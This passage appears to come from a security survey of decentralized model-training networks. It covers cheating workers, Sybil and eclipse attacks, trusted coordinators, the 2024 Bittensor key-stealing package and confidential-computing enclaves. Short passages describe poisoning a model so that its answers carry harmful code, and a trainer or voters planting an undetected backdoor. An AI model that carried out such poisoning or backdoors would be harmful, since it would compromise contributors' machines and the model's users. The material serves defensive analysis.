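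The trainer also calculates a match rate, the share of positions where its token choice agrees with the worker's, leaving out positions where the next token was almost certain. Honest workers with 16-bit software reached about 0.986, and workers with 8-bit weights about 0.965. The trainer excludes answers that have a match rate below 0.90 or contain even one very unlikely token.

Workers earn money only for matching tokens. This rule alone would not deter them from using a less precise model, because a 4-bit model on an older RTX 3090 GPU produced 59% more matching tokens per second than the correct model. However, the 4-bit model's match rate was only about 0.855, so the minimum match rate of 0.90 excludes it.

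Reliquary used the method to train a 9-billion-weight model from 22 October to 2 November 2026. The run took 158 steps and used 15.75 billion tokens from 161 accounts. The match rate was 0.979, and the trainer replaced 1.21% of tokens. During steps 3 to 6, the checks rejected eight groups of answers from a faulty or cheating worker whose match rate fell as low as 0.58. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, rose from 17.3% to 43.6%. The run shows that the system works, but Fanucci and El Hassani did not train a second model without substitution, so it is unclear whether substitution caused the improvement.

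The paper lists several ways a dishonest worker can still cheat. The worker can return only the groups of answers it likes, though it loses the pay for the others. It can change some tokens while staying within the limits. It can also choose early words with later random numbers in mind, because the random numbers for a whole answer are available before it starts writing. Preventing this would mean revealing the numbers one position at a time, which would slow the system down.

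When an answer contains suspicious tokens, the coordinator grades it again using the trainer's choices, but only after the model has trained on it. In the production run, the new grades differed for 70 of about 81,000 groups. The workers lost their pay for these groups, but the updates remained in the model.

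## Fake identities, isolation and denial of service on the network

An attacker can disrupt a training run through its network without computing any false updates, because a validator can judge only the work that reaches it and an average can include only the updates that arrive in time. The attacker can pose as many participants (a Sybil attack), surround one participant with hostile connections (an eclipse attack) or overload the machines that the run depends on (denial of service). How well each attack works depends on how participants join the run and find one another.

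### How contributors find each other

Contributors come and go, and many of their machines sit behind home routers that block incoming connections. Every network therefore needs a directory of who is taking part and a way to move data between machines that can't contact each other directly.

Node0-7.5B kept its directory in a distributed hash table (DHT), in which the participants store the entries. Pluralis took the table from Hivemind, an open-source training library that uses the Kademlia protocol. Kademlia gives every machine and every entry a long binary number as its ID. It measures the distance between two IDs by writing a 1 wherever their digits differ and a 0 wherever they match, so the distance between 0101 and 0110 is 0011, or 3. The machines closest to an entry's ID store that entry. Each machine knows many machines close to it and a few distant ones, so a search can halve the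 remaining distance at every step. A search among 1,700 machines takes about 11 steps. A new machine joins through a seed, an entry-point machine that is already running. Snewin reports that the table became a bottleneck as the network grew, so Pluralis ran more tables and separated them by stage.

Psyche uses a gossip network built with Iroh, a peer-to-peer networking library. Each node generates a 32-byte public key and uses it as its identity, regardless of its internet address. A node announces a new result to a few neighbors, which pass the announcement on to theirs. The announcement contains only a hash of the result and directions for fetching it, so a recipient can use the hash to check whether the result was altered. According to Nous Research, about 90% of connections are direct. Relay servers carry the rest. To connect directly through their routers, two machines send each other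 data at the same time, and each router lets the incoming data through because it looks like a reply.

In INTELLECT-2, a new worker sent its address and hardware details to a central discovery service, then waited for a signed invitation from the orchestrator, Prime Intellect's coordinating server. Jaghouar and colleagues explain that the worker did not need to know the orchestrator's address in advance, so installing the software did not reveal where to direct a denial-of-service attack. Contributors to Templar-1B and Covenant-72B found one another's cloud storage buckets through the blockchain, so they never had to connect to each other directly.

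Prime Intellect plans to replace its central services with a DHT, while Pluralis has moved from a DHT to a central directory. Pluralis runs this directory, the Metadata Store, on its own servers and tested it in its September 2026 run. According to Pluralis' *Training Architecture*, workers publish signed entries there, including their network addresses, but send activations directly to one another.

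### What a second identity costs

Anyone can generate public keys for free. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which gave the attack its name, argued that without a trusted authority a network can't prevent one party from posing as many, except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources. Training runs therefore require participants to commit some resource for each identity.

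| Run | Condition for joining | Cost of a second identity |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Consilience | Organizers' approval | A second approval |
| INTELLECT-2 | Suitable hardware and a stake | A second stake, which the worker loses if its files fail a check |
| Templar-1B | Registration on Bittensor | A second registration fee |
| Covenant-72B | Registration on Bittensor; at least eight B200 GPUs expected | A second fee, and about $50 an hour for a separate server |
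| Pluralis-8B | Software check and a free place in a stage | Rent for one more GPU and a median wait of 5.8 hours |

Approval is the strongest barrier, because a reviewer may notice that two applicants are the same, but a permissionless run has no approval step. An attacker pays a registration fee once and can spread it over a long run. An attacker who isn't caught gets a stake back, so for a patient one the main cost is having money tied up.

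Hardware was probably by far the largest cost of taking part in Covenant-72B. At Cruz's estimate of $50 an hour per server, ten accounts with their own servers would cost $12,000 a day and could fill half of the 20 places in a round if the validator selected them all. Ten single A100s would cost $300 a day at $1.25 an hour each, the price Cruz gives for Orion-100B. Lower hardware requirements let more people take part but also make fake participants cheaper, which helps an attacker who wants to collect the stages of a split model.

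### Whether the hardware exists

These prices apply only if each identity needs its own machine. Lidin and colleagues say Gauntlet has no control over who registers or what hardware they use. Contributors to Covenant-72B were expected to have eight B200 GPUs each, but one with less hardware would simply have struggled to finish its work in time.

INTELLECT-2's worker software detected each computer's GPU, memory and storage and checked that they were sufficient. This catches honest mistakes, but the computer's owner could change the software to report a GPU that doesn't exist.

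Pluralis also tests how far away a newcomer's machine is. Its *Quick Start* tells contributors to rent machines in North America, because a newcomer must be able to send a signal to the run's existing machines and get a reply in under 80 milliseconds. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so the machine that answers must be within about 8,000 kilometers. A distant machine can't shorten this delay, but a cheap server nearby might answer for it. The test also can't distinguish two machines from one machine with two accounts.

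Douceur pointed out that a network must test all identities at the same time, because otherwise one machine can pass the tests one after another. Gauntlet comes closest to doing this, because all its contributors submit updates in the same short window. A server shared by two accounts can therefore give each only half its computing time, and both should rank lower. But Gauntlet measures rank, not GPU time, so registering twice may still be profitable. None of these schemes proves that a particular GPU exists and serves only one account.

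Fake identities matter most where a run counts identities instead of work. In INTELLECT-2, a worker's influence depended on how many valid answers it submitted, and splitting one GPU among ten accounts produced no more answers. In Gauntlet, every selected account gets an equal share of the average. In Psyche, an attacker with many identities might be able to get an honest contributor removed by reporting it as unresponsive. Pluralis' *Running Agora* says that a machine earns "presence points" from the moment it joins. The machine earns these points before doing any training, because it processes no text until it has synchronized its weights, which takes 50 steps.

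### Surrounding one participant

Ethan Heilman and colleagues measured eclipse attacks on Bitcoin in *Eclipse Attacks on Bitcoin's Peer-to-Peer Network* (2015). At the time, a Bitcoin node opened eight outgoing connections and accepted up to 117 incoming ones. It stored other nodes' addresses in two tables, one for nodes it had connected to and one for nodes it had only heard about. The attack worked as follows:

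1. The attacker connected to the victim from many addresses, which filled the first table. It also sent the victim lists of useless addresses, which filled the second.
2. When the victim restarted, it chose new outgoing connections from its tables. The useless addresses did not answer, so it kept trying until it reached the attacker's.
3. The attacker also occupied the victim's incoming connections. From then on, the victim saw only what the attacker passed on.

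If each outgoing connection has a probability f of reaching the attacker, all eight reach the attacker with probability f⁸. That is 0.4% for f = 50%, 43% for f = 90% and 85% for f = 98%, so the attacker's addresses have to make up most of the tables. The software made the attack easier by preferring addresses it had seen recently. In the paper's tests on live nodes, a botnet with 400 addresses was enough. Bitcoin's developers later adopted several of the paper's proposed countermeasures.

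In *Total Eclipse of the Heart* (2022), Prünster, Marsalek and Zefferer found a similar weakness in IPFS, a file-sharing network. They generated many identities in advance and used them to push out a chosen node's connections to honest nodes. IPFS's developers then changed the software. Pluralis carries activations over libp2p, the networking library that IPFS uses, but a training system built on libp2p does not necessarily share the weakness.

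An attacker can also make a single DHT entry unavailable. If a network of 1,700 machines lets each one choose its ID, a random ID has about a 1-in-1,700 chance of being closer to a given entry than any honest machine's. An attacker could find 20 such IDs in about 34,000 attempts, which takes a laptop seconds. Machines with those IDs would then store the entry, for example the list of workers in one stage, and could refuse to return it. Signatures prevent machines from forging entries but don't stop them from withholding them. In Node0-7.5B, the attacker would first have had to get its machines past Pluralis's Authorizer.

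These studies concern other kinds of network, so the effects on a training run are inferred from how the systems work. A Psyche client gets the list of participants from the blockchain, so hostile neighbors can't invent participants unless they also control the client's access to the chain, but they can withhold results. The isolated client would miss updates, its weights would drift from the shared model, and it would report honest contributors as unresponsive. Those contributors would report it too, and because they outnumber it, the coordinator would probably remove it, leaving the run with one fewer machine.

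A newcomer is more exposed because it doesn't yet have the model. Psyche lets newcomers download the weights piece by piece from other clients. If an attacker controlled all of those clients, a newcomer with no trusted hash to check the weights against could start from altered ones. Psyche's other option, downloading the checkpoint from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, avoids this.

Isolating a validator would do the most harm. If an attacker hid a rival's updates from the validator for eight rounds, which is less than three hours in Covenant-72B, Gauntlet's penalties for missing updates would cut the rival's μ, its score for training on assigned text, by 90%. The rival's updates would then probably be left out of the average. This attack is difficult because the validator downloads each update from Cloudflare's storage buckets, not through other participants. Workers in INTELLECT-2 were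 similarly hard to isolate because they did not connect to one another, though they had to trust whoever ran the relays.

### Late and missing work

An attacker may only need to slow a contributor down to exclude it, because Gauntlet ignores updates that arrive outside the submission window. A compressed Covenant-72B update of 2 GB takes 32 seconds to upload at 500 megabits a second. If junk traffic took up 90% of the connection, the upload would take more than five minutes, while a normal round spends only 70 seconds on everything except computation. The update would arrive too late, and the contributor would lose 20 minutes of work. However, the attacker would need the contributor's own IP address, which the location of its storage bucket does not reveal.

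Lidin and colleagues kept slightly more contributors active in the Covenant-72B run than it needed, so that others could quickly replace any that dropped out. When fewer contributors took part in the middle of the run, training took longer, and the team held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps, or more than six days, to reach the planned amount of text.

In pipeline-parallel training, losing every worker in one stage stops the run. Workers in Pluralis's current design route around single failures, so according to Pluralis a step stalls only if a whole stage becomes unreachable. But a hostile worker can read the list of workers in the next stage to find out which machines to flood. Pluralis's example layout has two workers per stage. If each had a 1 gigabit per second connection, the fastest contributor link that Avraham and colleagues mention, filling both would take 2 gigabits per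 second of junk traffic. Pluralis-8B had about 16 machines in each middle stage, so taking a whole stage offline would have been harder.

A hostile worker could also disrupt training without a flood. Pluralis's software sends each batch to the worker with the least accumulated processing time and estimates each worker's speed from its responses. A worker that responded quickly without doing the computation might therefore attract more batches, all of which would be lost. Reports of a lost batch go back to the worker that started it, which might help identify the culprit. Avraham and colleagues listed defenses against deliberately disruptive participants as future work in May 2026.

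A worker that leaves during averaging also affects the others. In Node0-7.5B, three workers in a stage would each average a third of the gradient. If one left partway through, the others could average only two-thirds of it. Snewin reports that some workers averaged with only 10% of their peers, apparently because of ordinary failures. Training continued, but the workers' copies drifted apart. An attacker who can easily create identities could join and leave during averaging on purpose.

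### What each defense depends on

Prime Intellect put trusted relay servers between the workers. The relays limited requests, admitted only active workers, and had firewalls that could quickly block any worker that misbehaved. Workers chose relays in proportion to success rate times bandwidth, so a flooded relay automatically lost traffic. They also retried underused relays from time to time. Prime Intellect considered letting workers pass the model weights to one another but decided against it because this would have revealed their internet addresses and exposed them to flooding attacks.

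If a worker stopped responding, other workers took over its share. The orchestrator and the discovery service were the weak points, because Prime Intellect couldn't have admitted new workers or assigned new tasks without them. Depending on these services added less risk than it would have in a data-parallel run, because training already depended on a single trusted cluster that computed all the updates.

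Templar-1B and Covenant-72B relied on cloud storage, so contributors didn't have to open their machines to incoming traffic. Cloudflare is also much harder to flood than a home connection. The storage service's timestamps, combined with the blockchain's clock, gave everyone the same deadline. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the system is only as reliable as its cloud provider. Cloudflare reported that R2, the storage service Covenant-72B used, was down for 59 minutes on 6 February 2025, almost as long as three of that run's rounds.

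An outage of this kind would delay a data-parallel run without destroying the model, because every contributor has the weights. If the company closed the contributors' accounts, they would have to move to another provider. The validator with the largest stake is another weak point. Knocking it offline in Templar-1B would have left contributors without a list of updates to average, and so without a common model for the next round. Lidin and colleagues say that later versions could decentralize this role. INTELLECT-2 similarly depended on Cloudflare to protect the public interfaces of its central services.

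Psyche's coordinator runs on the Solana blockchain instead of a central server. When training pauses for lack of clients or witness confirmations, some clients save a checkpoint, and according to LambdaClass the run resumes when new nodes join. The checkpoint protects the work already done, but an attacker can stop the run by not responding.

Suppose that Psyche draws five witnesses at random for each step and needs four confirmations, and that an attacker controls 10% of a large pool of clients. Whenever two or more of the five witnesses belong to the attacker, they can withhold their confirmations and cause a pause. The chance of this is

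1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 8%

so training would pause about once every 12 steps. Requiring only three confirmations would reduce the chance to about 0.9%. But it would also make it easier for the attacker's witnesses to confirm a result that nobody else had received, raising the chance from 0.05% to 0.9% per step. Nous Research's health checks look for clients that stop sharing results, so they might not catch a witness that trains normally but withholds its confirmations.

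Psyche also stops if Solana stops, as Solana did for about five hours in February 2024. Consilience's whitelist has so far kept outsiders from testing how easily they could force a pause.

For a permissionless run, storage buckets currently look like the best of the three defenses. They make the run dependent on one company, but an attacker has to overwhelm that company's network instead of a volunteer's home connection. The Covenant-72B training run used this approach and finished in about three months. Psyche depends less on any one company, but it would need a reliable way to limit fake identities before opening to everyone.

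## Trust in coordinators, validators and client software

The organizers of a run can do more harm than an attacker on the network, because contributors install the organizers' software and train the model they supply. Researchers often call decentralized runs trustless, usually meaning only that the organizers need not trust the contributors. Jaghouar and colleagues, for example, call INTELLECT-2's outside workers trustless and the cluster that trained the model trusted.

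*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two forms of central control: algorithmic centralization, where a single server combines the updates, and operational centralization, where one organization assigns work to each machine and monitors it. INTELLECT-2 had both. Contributors to Covenant-72B combined the updates themselves, but a validator chose which ones to use. When the paper appeared in July 2025, no training protocol was fully decentralized, although Prime Intellect had stated full decentralization as a goal.

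### The trusted parties in INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect controlled the training cluster, the validators, the relay servers and the orchestrator. The table shows what each could do if its operator were dishonest or an attacker broke in.

| Party | Possible harm | What a worker could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Train on answers of its own choosing, or plant a backdoor | A drop in the model's abilities, but probably not a backdoor |
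| Validators | Reject honest files, which costs the worker its stake, or accept an accomplice's bad ones | An unfair rejection of its own file, by recomputing the fingerprints with the same weights |
| Relay servers | Send altered weights to some workers, or none | A checksum that doesn't match, or differs between relays |
| Orchestrator | Remove workers, or send them harmful programs to run | Its own removal, and the programs it receives if it inspects them |

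Jaghouar and colleagues describe no way for a worker to appeal an unfair rejection, so a worker with proof would still have had to persuade Prime Intellect.

The checksum protects workers against damaged files and careless tampering. The training cluster computes it and sends it to the relays, so an attacker who controlled a relay could replace both the weights and the checksum with a matching pair. A worker could catch this by comparing the checksums from several relays. The cluster could also sign each checksum with a key that the relays don't have, as the orchestrator did with its invitations to workers.

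A matching checksum shows only that the worker has the file the cluster sent. To check the training itself, workers would need a record of the updates and a way to repeat some of them. Training Witnesses, the step-by-step record that Liu and Sharma developed in 2026, might provide this. Liu and Sharma prove an upper limit on the chance that a verifier accepts a run with a given number of false updates. A second limit covers a trainer that does every step honestly but releases a model that appears nowhere in the record. They designed the method for ordinary training, so it would need adapting to updates computed from workers' answers.

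### The validator with the most stake

Templar-1B and Covenant-72B had no central trainer that could alter the weights. In Templar-1B, however, the validator with the largest stake published the list of updates to average and the location of the checkpoints. A dishonest validator in that position could have listed accomplices' updates and left out better ones.

Contributors could have detected this because every update was public. Anyone with a suitable machine could run the Gauntlet scoring system's loss test on listed and unlisted updates. A single odd choice would be weak evidence, since the test uses random text, but a validator that kept choosing poor updates would stand out.

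Contributors have a harder time acting on what they find. They can change their own software, but Lidin and colleagues explain that the incentives push contributors to apply the same updates as the validator. Templar-1B's synchronization check tolerated a gap of about three updates. A contributor could therefore refuse three updates, but if it refused a fourth, it might lose part of its score at every check.

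Lidin and colleagues see an advantage in this pressure because it lets the system spread new rules easily, but a bad instruction would spread just as easily. To resist one, contributors would have to agree on another list, or token holders would have to move enough stake to a different validator.

An altered checkpoint is easier to catch. Contributors who have kept up with the run can compare its weights with their own, allowing for small differences because rounding can change the hash of an honest copy. A newcomer has no copy to compare, and rebuilding Covenant-72B from its starting weights would require downloading about 208 TB of selected updates, which takes more than five weeks at 500 megabits a second. The newcomer could instead ask several established contributors for the hash of a checkpoint they had checked, but this works only if those contributors are independent of the validator.

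*Cortex-FL* (2026) describes a design that divides this power among several participants. In each round, some participants propose updates, and others act as voters who check that each update has the right names, shapes and data types and that its values are finite and within bounds. The voters then combine the updates and test the result against the previous model on the same validation data. Each voter submits a hidden vote and reveals it later, so voters can't copy one another. A blockchain program selects the checkpoint for the next round, and participants verify their downloads by hash.

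With voting, no single party can impose a model on everyone. A dishonest majority still could, and honest voters would approve a backdoored model if the backdoor did not change its validation results.

### Who can change Psyche's coordinator

Nous Research calls the Psyche network "fault-tolerant and censorship-resistant" because its coordinator runs on the Solana blockchain. The failure of a single server can't stop the coordinator, but someone may be able to rewrite the coordinator's program.

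Every upgradeable Solana program has an upgrade authority, a key whose holder can replace the program's code. MLH's tutorial *Decide who is allowed to upgrade the program* explains that the wallet that installs a program receives this authority and can use it without anyone else's permission. The holder can transfer the key, place it under the joint control of several people, or give it up permanently, after which the code can't be changed.

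Nous Research's description of Psyche doesn't identify who holds the authority to change the coordinator program. If Nous installed the program in the usual way and has not transferred that authority, Nous holds it. Anyone can look up the authority's address on the blockchain, but the address doesn't show who owns it or how many people share the key.

With that key, a dishonest owner or a thief could rewrite the program to exclude participants or choose accomplices as witnesses. Clients upload checkpoints to Hugging Face and report the link to the coordinator, so the attacker could also send newcomers to an altered checkpoint. Contributors would see that the code had changed because Solana records upgrades publicly, but to find out how, they would have to analyze the new machine code or match it to published source code. Established clients would still have the model, so they could continue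 with a new coordinator if they agreed on one.

Pluralis can exclude contributors without changing any code. Its admission service, the Authorizer, has checks that the operator can switch on individually, according to Avraham and colleagues. Workers must also refresh their credentials during the run, so Pluralis could refuse to renew a contributor's credentials at any time. The contributor would notice the refusal but could not tell whether a technical fault, a rule or a grudge caused it.

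### Running the organizers' programs

INTELLECT-2's workers gave the orchestrator considerable control over their machines. Each worker regularly contacted the orchestrator, which could reply with a task. The worker then used Docker to run the task in a container, an isolated environment for programs, with the storage folders, settings and start command that the orchestrator specified. The operator could read the program's logs and restart it. A program inside a container could also send the worker software requests to upload files from its storage folders.

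Prime Intellect's orchestrator let an organizer update many machines without involving their owners. An attacker who took it over could send a harmful program to every active worker. Containers offer some protection, but the worker software needed direct access to Docker, and anyone who controls Docker can usually start a container that reads the entire disk. Prime Intellect published the worker's code, so contributors could inspect it before joining, but not the tasks the orchestrator would send later.

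Pluralis asks contributors for a Hugging Face access token. According to Pluralis' *Contributor Join Flow*, the service uses the token only to identify the contributor and needs no permission to read or write files. A contributor who reuses a token with write access would expose their models if the client software were hacked. Pluralis also recommends running the client in Docker, but contributors can run it directly on their machines instead.

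Files from other contributors can also contain malicious code. PyTorch, the most widely used software for training models, saves files by default in Python's pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and these can include commands to run other code. PyTorch's loading function, torch.load, has a weights_only setting that is supposed to block such commands. In April 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed that in versions up to 2.5.1, a specially made file could run code even with this setting on. Version 2.6 fixed the flaw (CVE-2025-32434).

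In a run like Covenant-72B, each contributor opens files from up to 20 strangers every round, and the validator opens them as well. If such a run used pickle files and a vulnerable version of PyTorch, one malicious update could give an attacker control of every machine that loaded it. The attacker could then steal keys or change scores without passing the loss test. Hashes don't prevent this, since a malicious file has a valid hash too. Checking an update's shapes and values doesn't help if the program has to open the file first. The safetensors format avoids the problem because its files contain only numbers and a description of their layout.

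INTELLECT-2's workers also ran code written by the model. About 26,000 of the run's 285,000 problems asked for a Python program, and the workers tested these programs on their own machines. If Prime Intellect drew the problems evenly, that was roughly 370 programs in each step of 4,096 answers. The workers filtered the code, then ran it in a sandbox, a restricted environment. Jaghouar and colleagues considered this sufficient for simple puzzles but wrote that tasks with access to files would need stronger isolation.

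An attacker could try to exploit this arrangement by poisoning the model so that it includes harmful code in its answers. Every worker would run that code while testing the answers, with only the sandbox for protection. The attacker could study the sandbox in advance because Prime Intellect published its software.

### The Bittensor theft of July 2024

Contributors to paid runs often keep a wallet key on the same machine as the organizers' software. Bittensor wallets have two keys. The hotkey signs routine operations and usually stays on that machine. The coldkey controls the money, and its owner normally keeps it encrypted and enters a password to use it.

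On 22 May 2024, an attacker uploaded a fake version 6.12.2 of Bittensor's software to PyPI, the public library from which Python users install packages. The package looked legitimate, but when users decrypted their private keys, it sent the keys to the attacker's server, according to Bittensor's Opentensor Foundation, as quoted in The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024).

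Manifold, a company that builds on Bittensor, reported in *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024) that the attacker used leaked PyPI credentials and altered only one file, wallet.py. They added a function called "validate", which sent keys to an address on opentensor.io, while the foundation's real site was opentensor.ai. The wallet called this function whenever a program used either of its two keys. If the transfer failed, the function ignored the error, so the user saw nothing unusual.

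The foundation released the real version 6.12.2 at about 9:30 pm UTC the same day, but PyPI rejected it because it already had a package with that number. Manifold reports that the release process had no automated checks beforehand, and that a long upgrade of the blockchain may have hidden the error message. Users could have detected the fake by comparing it with the code on GitHub, where the foundation had also published the release. Checking the package against a hash from PyPI would not have helped, since the hash would have matched the fake.

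The attacker waited almost six weeks before emptying the wallets on 2 July. The times below are in UTC and come from the foundation and Manifold.

- 7:06 pm: The attacker began transferring victims' funds, according to the foundation. Manifold puts the draining of large validators at 7:15.
- 7:20 pm: The attacker started moving the tokens across a bridge, a service that exchanges TAO for a matching token on the Ethereum blockchain. The first 3,000 TAO got through.
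- 7:26 pm: The foundation noticed an unusual volume of transfers.
- 7:31 pm: Manifold and the bridge's operators shut the bridge. The attacker sent another 10,000 TAO, which got stuck.
- 7:41 pm: The foundation put the blockchain's validators behind a firewall, in what it called "safe mode". No machine could connect to the chain, and all transactions stopped.

The attacker took about 32,000 TAO, then worth $8 million. The foundation said the likely victims had downloaded the package between 22 and 29 May and then staked tokens, transferred them or delegated them, which means lending one's voting power to a validator. Users of third-party applications were probably safe. Rekt's *Bittensor* reports that ZachXBT, an independent investigator who traces stolen cryptocurrency, may have linked the attacker to an earlier theft on 1 June, in which one holder lost more than 28,000 TAO, worth $11.2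 million.

The foundation stressed that the attack had not affected the blockchain and called the protocol "uncompromised and secure". It removed the package, reviewed its code and promised more frequent audits. But the victims had only installed the software from its usual source, so the protocol's security did not protect them.

In a later lawsuit, the plaintiff alleges that the defendants used Opentensor's own key to upload the package and had registered the lookalike domain two days earlier, according to a court order in *justm2j llc v brewer* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Alleged $30 Million Bittensor Thieves Must Face Wiretap Claims* (2025) describes the defendants as two former employees and a rejected job applicant, and puts the alleged theft at about $30.3 million. In November 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed part of the case but allowed the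 wiretap claims to proceed. The court has not ruled on whether the allegations are true. If they are, the attacker had once been one of the people whom users of the software had to trust.

Bittensor's foundation stopped the whole chain 15 minutes after noticing the theft. It could do this only because it controlled the chain's validators or could count on their operators. These validators process transactions and are different from those that score contributors. The Block reported on 4 July that the last transaction had gone through about 35 hours earlier. The foundation planned to resume operations gradually after reviewing its code.

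The halt probably limited the losses, but it also froze every honest user's tokens. A similar halt during Templar-1B, a later training run that relied on the chain, would have stopped payments and left contributors without a common deadline.

### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, a month after reporting on Covenant-72B, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, blamed Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves. The two had co-authored the paper that introduced Gauntlet.

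Three people, known as the triumvirate, manage the shared key that approves upgrades to Bittensor. In a statement quoted in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare claimed that Steeves effectively controlled the triumvirate and deployed changes whenever he chose. Dare also accused Steeves of suspending token payments to the three subnets run by Covenant AI, taking away the team's control of its community channels, deprecating its infrastructure and selling large amounts of tokens to pressure the company during disputes.

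Steeves replied the next day that he did "not have the ability to suspend emissions," the network's token payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had sold some of his holdings in the three subnets' own tokens because the subnets were not running and their code was destroying nearly all the tokens meant for miners. Under Bittensor's rules, trades in a subnet's token change how much the network pays that subnet, but he said he had no more privileges than any other holder.

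Steeves said the sales were less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He said Dare had closed the community channels himself, and that he had only temporarily stopped Dare from deleting criticism. He wrote that he did not know what the claim about infrastructure meant.

The two accounts agree that Steeves sold tokens, and his explanation implies that the sales affected the subnets' payments. A large holder could therefore reduce a team's income without any special power to suspend payments. Outsiders can check on the blockchain how much he sold and when, but they can't tell from it whether the other two members of the triumvirate act independently. Steeves's reply did not address this question, which matters most to contributors because whoever controls upgrades can change the payment rules for everyone.

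The dispute also reduced the value of payments across the network, including those to people who had no part in it. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement and later traded at around $262. Covenant-72B was not affected because the team had already finished it and published the weights.

Dare said the team would continue its training work outside Bittensor. Steeves predicted Covenant AI's former subnets would be the first to run "headless", apparently meaning without a team in charge. He also announced a plan to tie ownership of a subnet to tokens that its team has locked up. Investors would see well in advance if an owner had unlocked its tokens, and could sell first or support another team to run the subnet. The plan would give contributors some warning before a team left, but would not change who approves upgrades to the network.

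## Hiding a model from the owner of the machine that trains it

An organizer who wants to keep a model secret would have to trust contributors not to copy it. During training, the weights normally sit unencrypted in the machine's memory, where its owner can copy them. Encrypting the disk and the internet connection doesn't prevent this, because the machine decrypts the weights before using them.

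Confidential computing tries to hide the model by running the training inside a hardware enclave that the owner can't read. Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation instead use mathematics to let machines calculate with numbers that stay hidden. Zero-knowledge proofs don't help, because the machine that makes the proof still needs the weights.

### How a run could use enclaves

On a GPU server, part of the enclave is a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and the host system that runs it can normally read its memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt this memory with keys that the host system never has. Nvidia's confidential mode extends the protection to the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how the chips set this up. An organizer could use it as follows:

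1. The organizer encrypts a checkpoint and keeps the key on its own server. The contributor downloads the encrypted file.
2. The contributor's server starts its GPU in confidential mode and opens a confidential virtual machine. The GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed.
3. The GPU and its driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, agree on a shared key and encrypt the data they send each other.
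4. The CPU and the GPU each produce an attestation, a signed report that identifies the chip and the software loaded at startup. The signatures trace back to the manufacturers.
5. The organizer's server checks the signatures and compares the reported software with the approved version. If they match, it sends the checkpoint key to the virtual machine.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and trains. It encrypts its update before sending it out.

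The encryption between the CPU and the GPU uses a new counter value for each message, so the same data is encrypted differently each time. A tag on each message reveals tampering, and the counter reveals when someone resends an old message. Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted in its eight-GPU mode, while the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, encrypts them. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* that an attacker can't tamper with the GPU's own memory, which is in the same package as the chip.

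In a data-parallel run, the validator would need an enclave too, because it also holds the weights. Contributors could not post readable updates, as Covenant-72B's contributors did, because anyone with one checkpoint could use those updates to rebuild every later model.

Attestation could also prevent cheating, because a contributor who can run only the approved training program can't submit an invented update. This holds only if the program itself loads the assigned text and the enclave is secure. Contributors would no longer be able to tune their own settings, as with any exact check.

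### The effect on training speed

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports on models trained with and without confidential mode on one server with eight B200 GPUs. One of the models was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which publishes attestation software.

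| Model | Time per step, unprotected | Time per step, confidential | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion weights, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion weights | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The GPUs calculated as fast as before, and all the extra time came from encrypting the traffic between them. A 13% slowdown would lengthen a Covenant-72B contributor's 20 minutes of training to 22.6 minutes, and would add about $14,000 to the $109,000 cost of renting a server for the whole run.

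Lee and colleagues had found much larger slowdowns when they emulated this encryption on four GPUs. Training took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2-XL. Their GPUs exchanged gradients in many small messages and had to encrypt, decrypt and verify each one. Combining the messages reduced the slowdown to 3.03 times. The B200 results are a better guide to current hardware because Asad and Grunseid timed Nvidia's actual confidential mode. But they divided each model among the eight GPUs, while Lee and colleagues gave every GPU a full copy, so the two studies measured different traffic.

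Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across several servers. Confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly, so data must pass through the CPU. This is a serious drawback in a data center but probably a minor one over the internet. Small transfers were slow in confidential mode. But in one of their comparisons, data moved from the CPU to the GPU at 28 gigabits a second (3.5 GB/s), seven times the speed of the fastest connection reported for INTELLECT-1.

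### Hardware without the feature

Nvidia lists the H100, H200, B200 and the server edition of the RTX Pro 6000 as supporting confidential computing. The newer Rubin platform supports it too, according to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*. The list doesn't include Nvidia's consumer GeForce cards or the A100, which Macrocosmos rented for Orion-100B. The DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work, also lacks support, according to a reply in the Nvidia forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*. Confidential computing on a supported GPU also requires a CPU with TDX or AMD's equivalent.

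Enclaves would therefore exclude most of the people who trained Pluralis-8B on home GPUs. The B200 servers used for Covenant-72B have suitable GPUs, but contributors could read the weights, as they could in INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2. None of these four runs used enclaves to hide the model.

### Attacks on server memory

Since 2025, researchers have broken server enclaves with small circuit boards called interposers, which fit between a memory module and its slot. These attacks work because server CPUs encrypt the same data at the same main memory address identically every time, and can't tell whether the data they read back is current. The links to the GPU are protected against both problems. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers had stronger memory protection, but chip makers gave it up to increase the protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto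 and colleagues, 2026).

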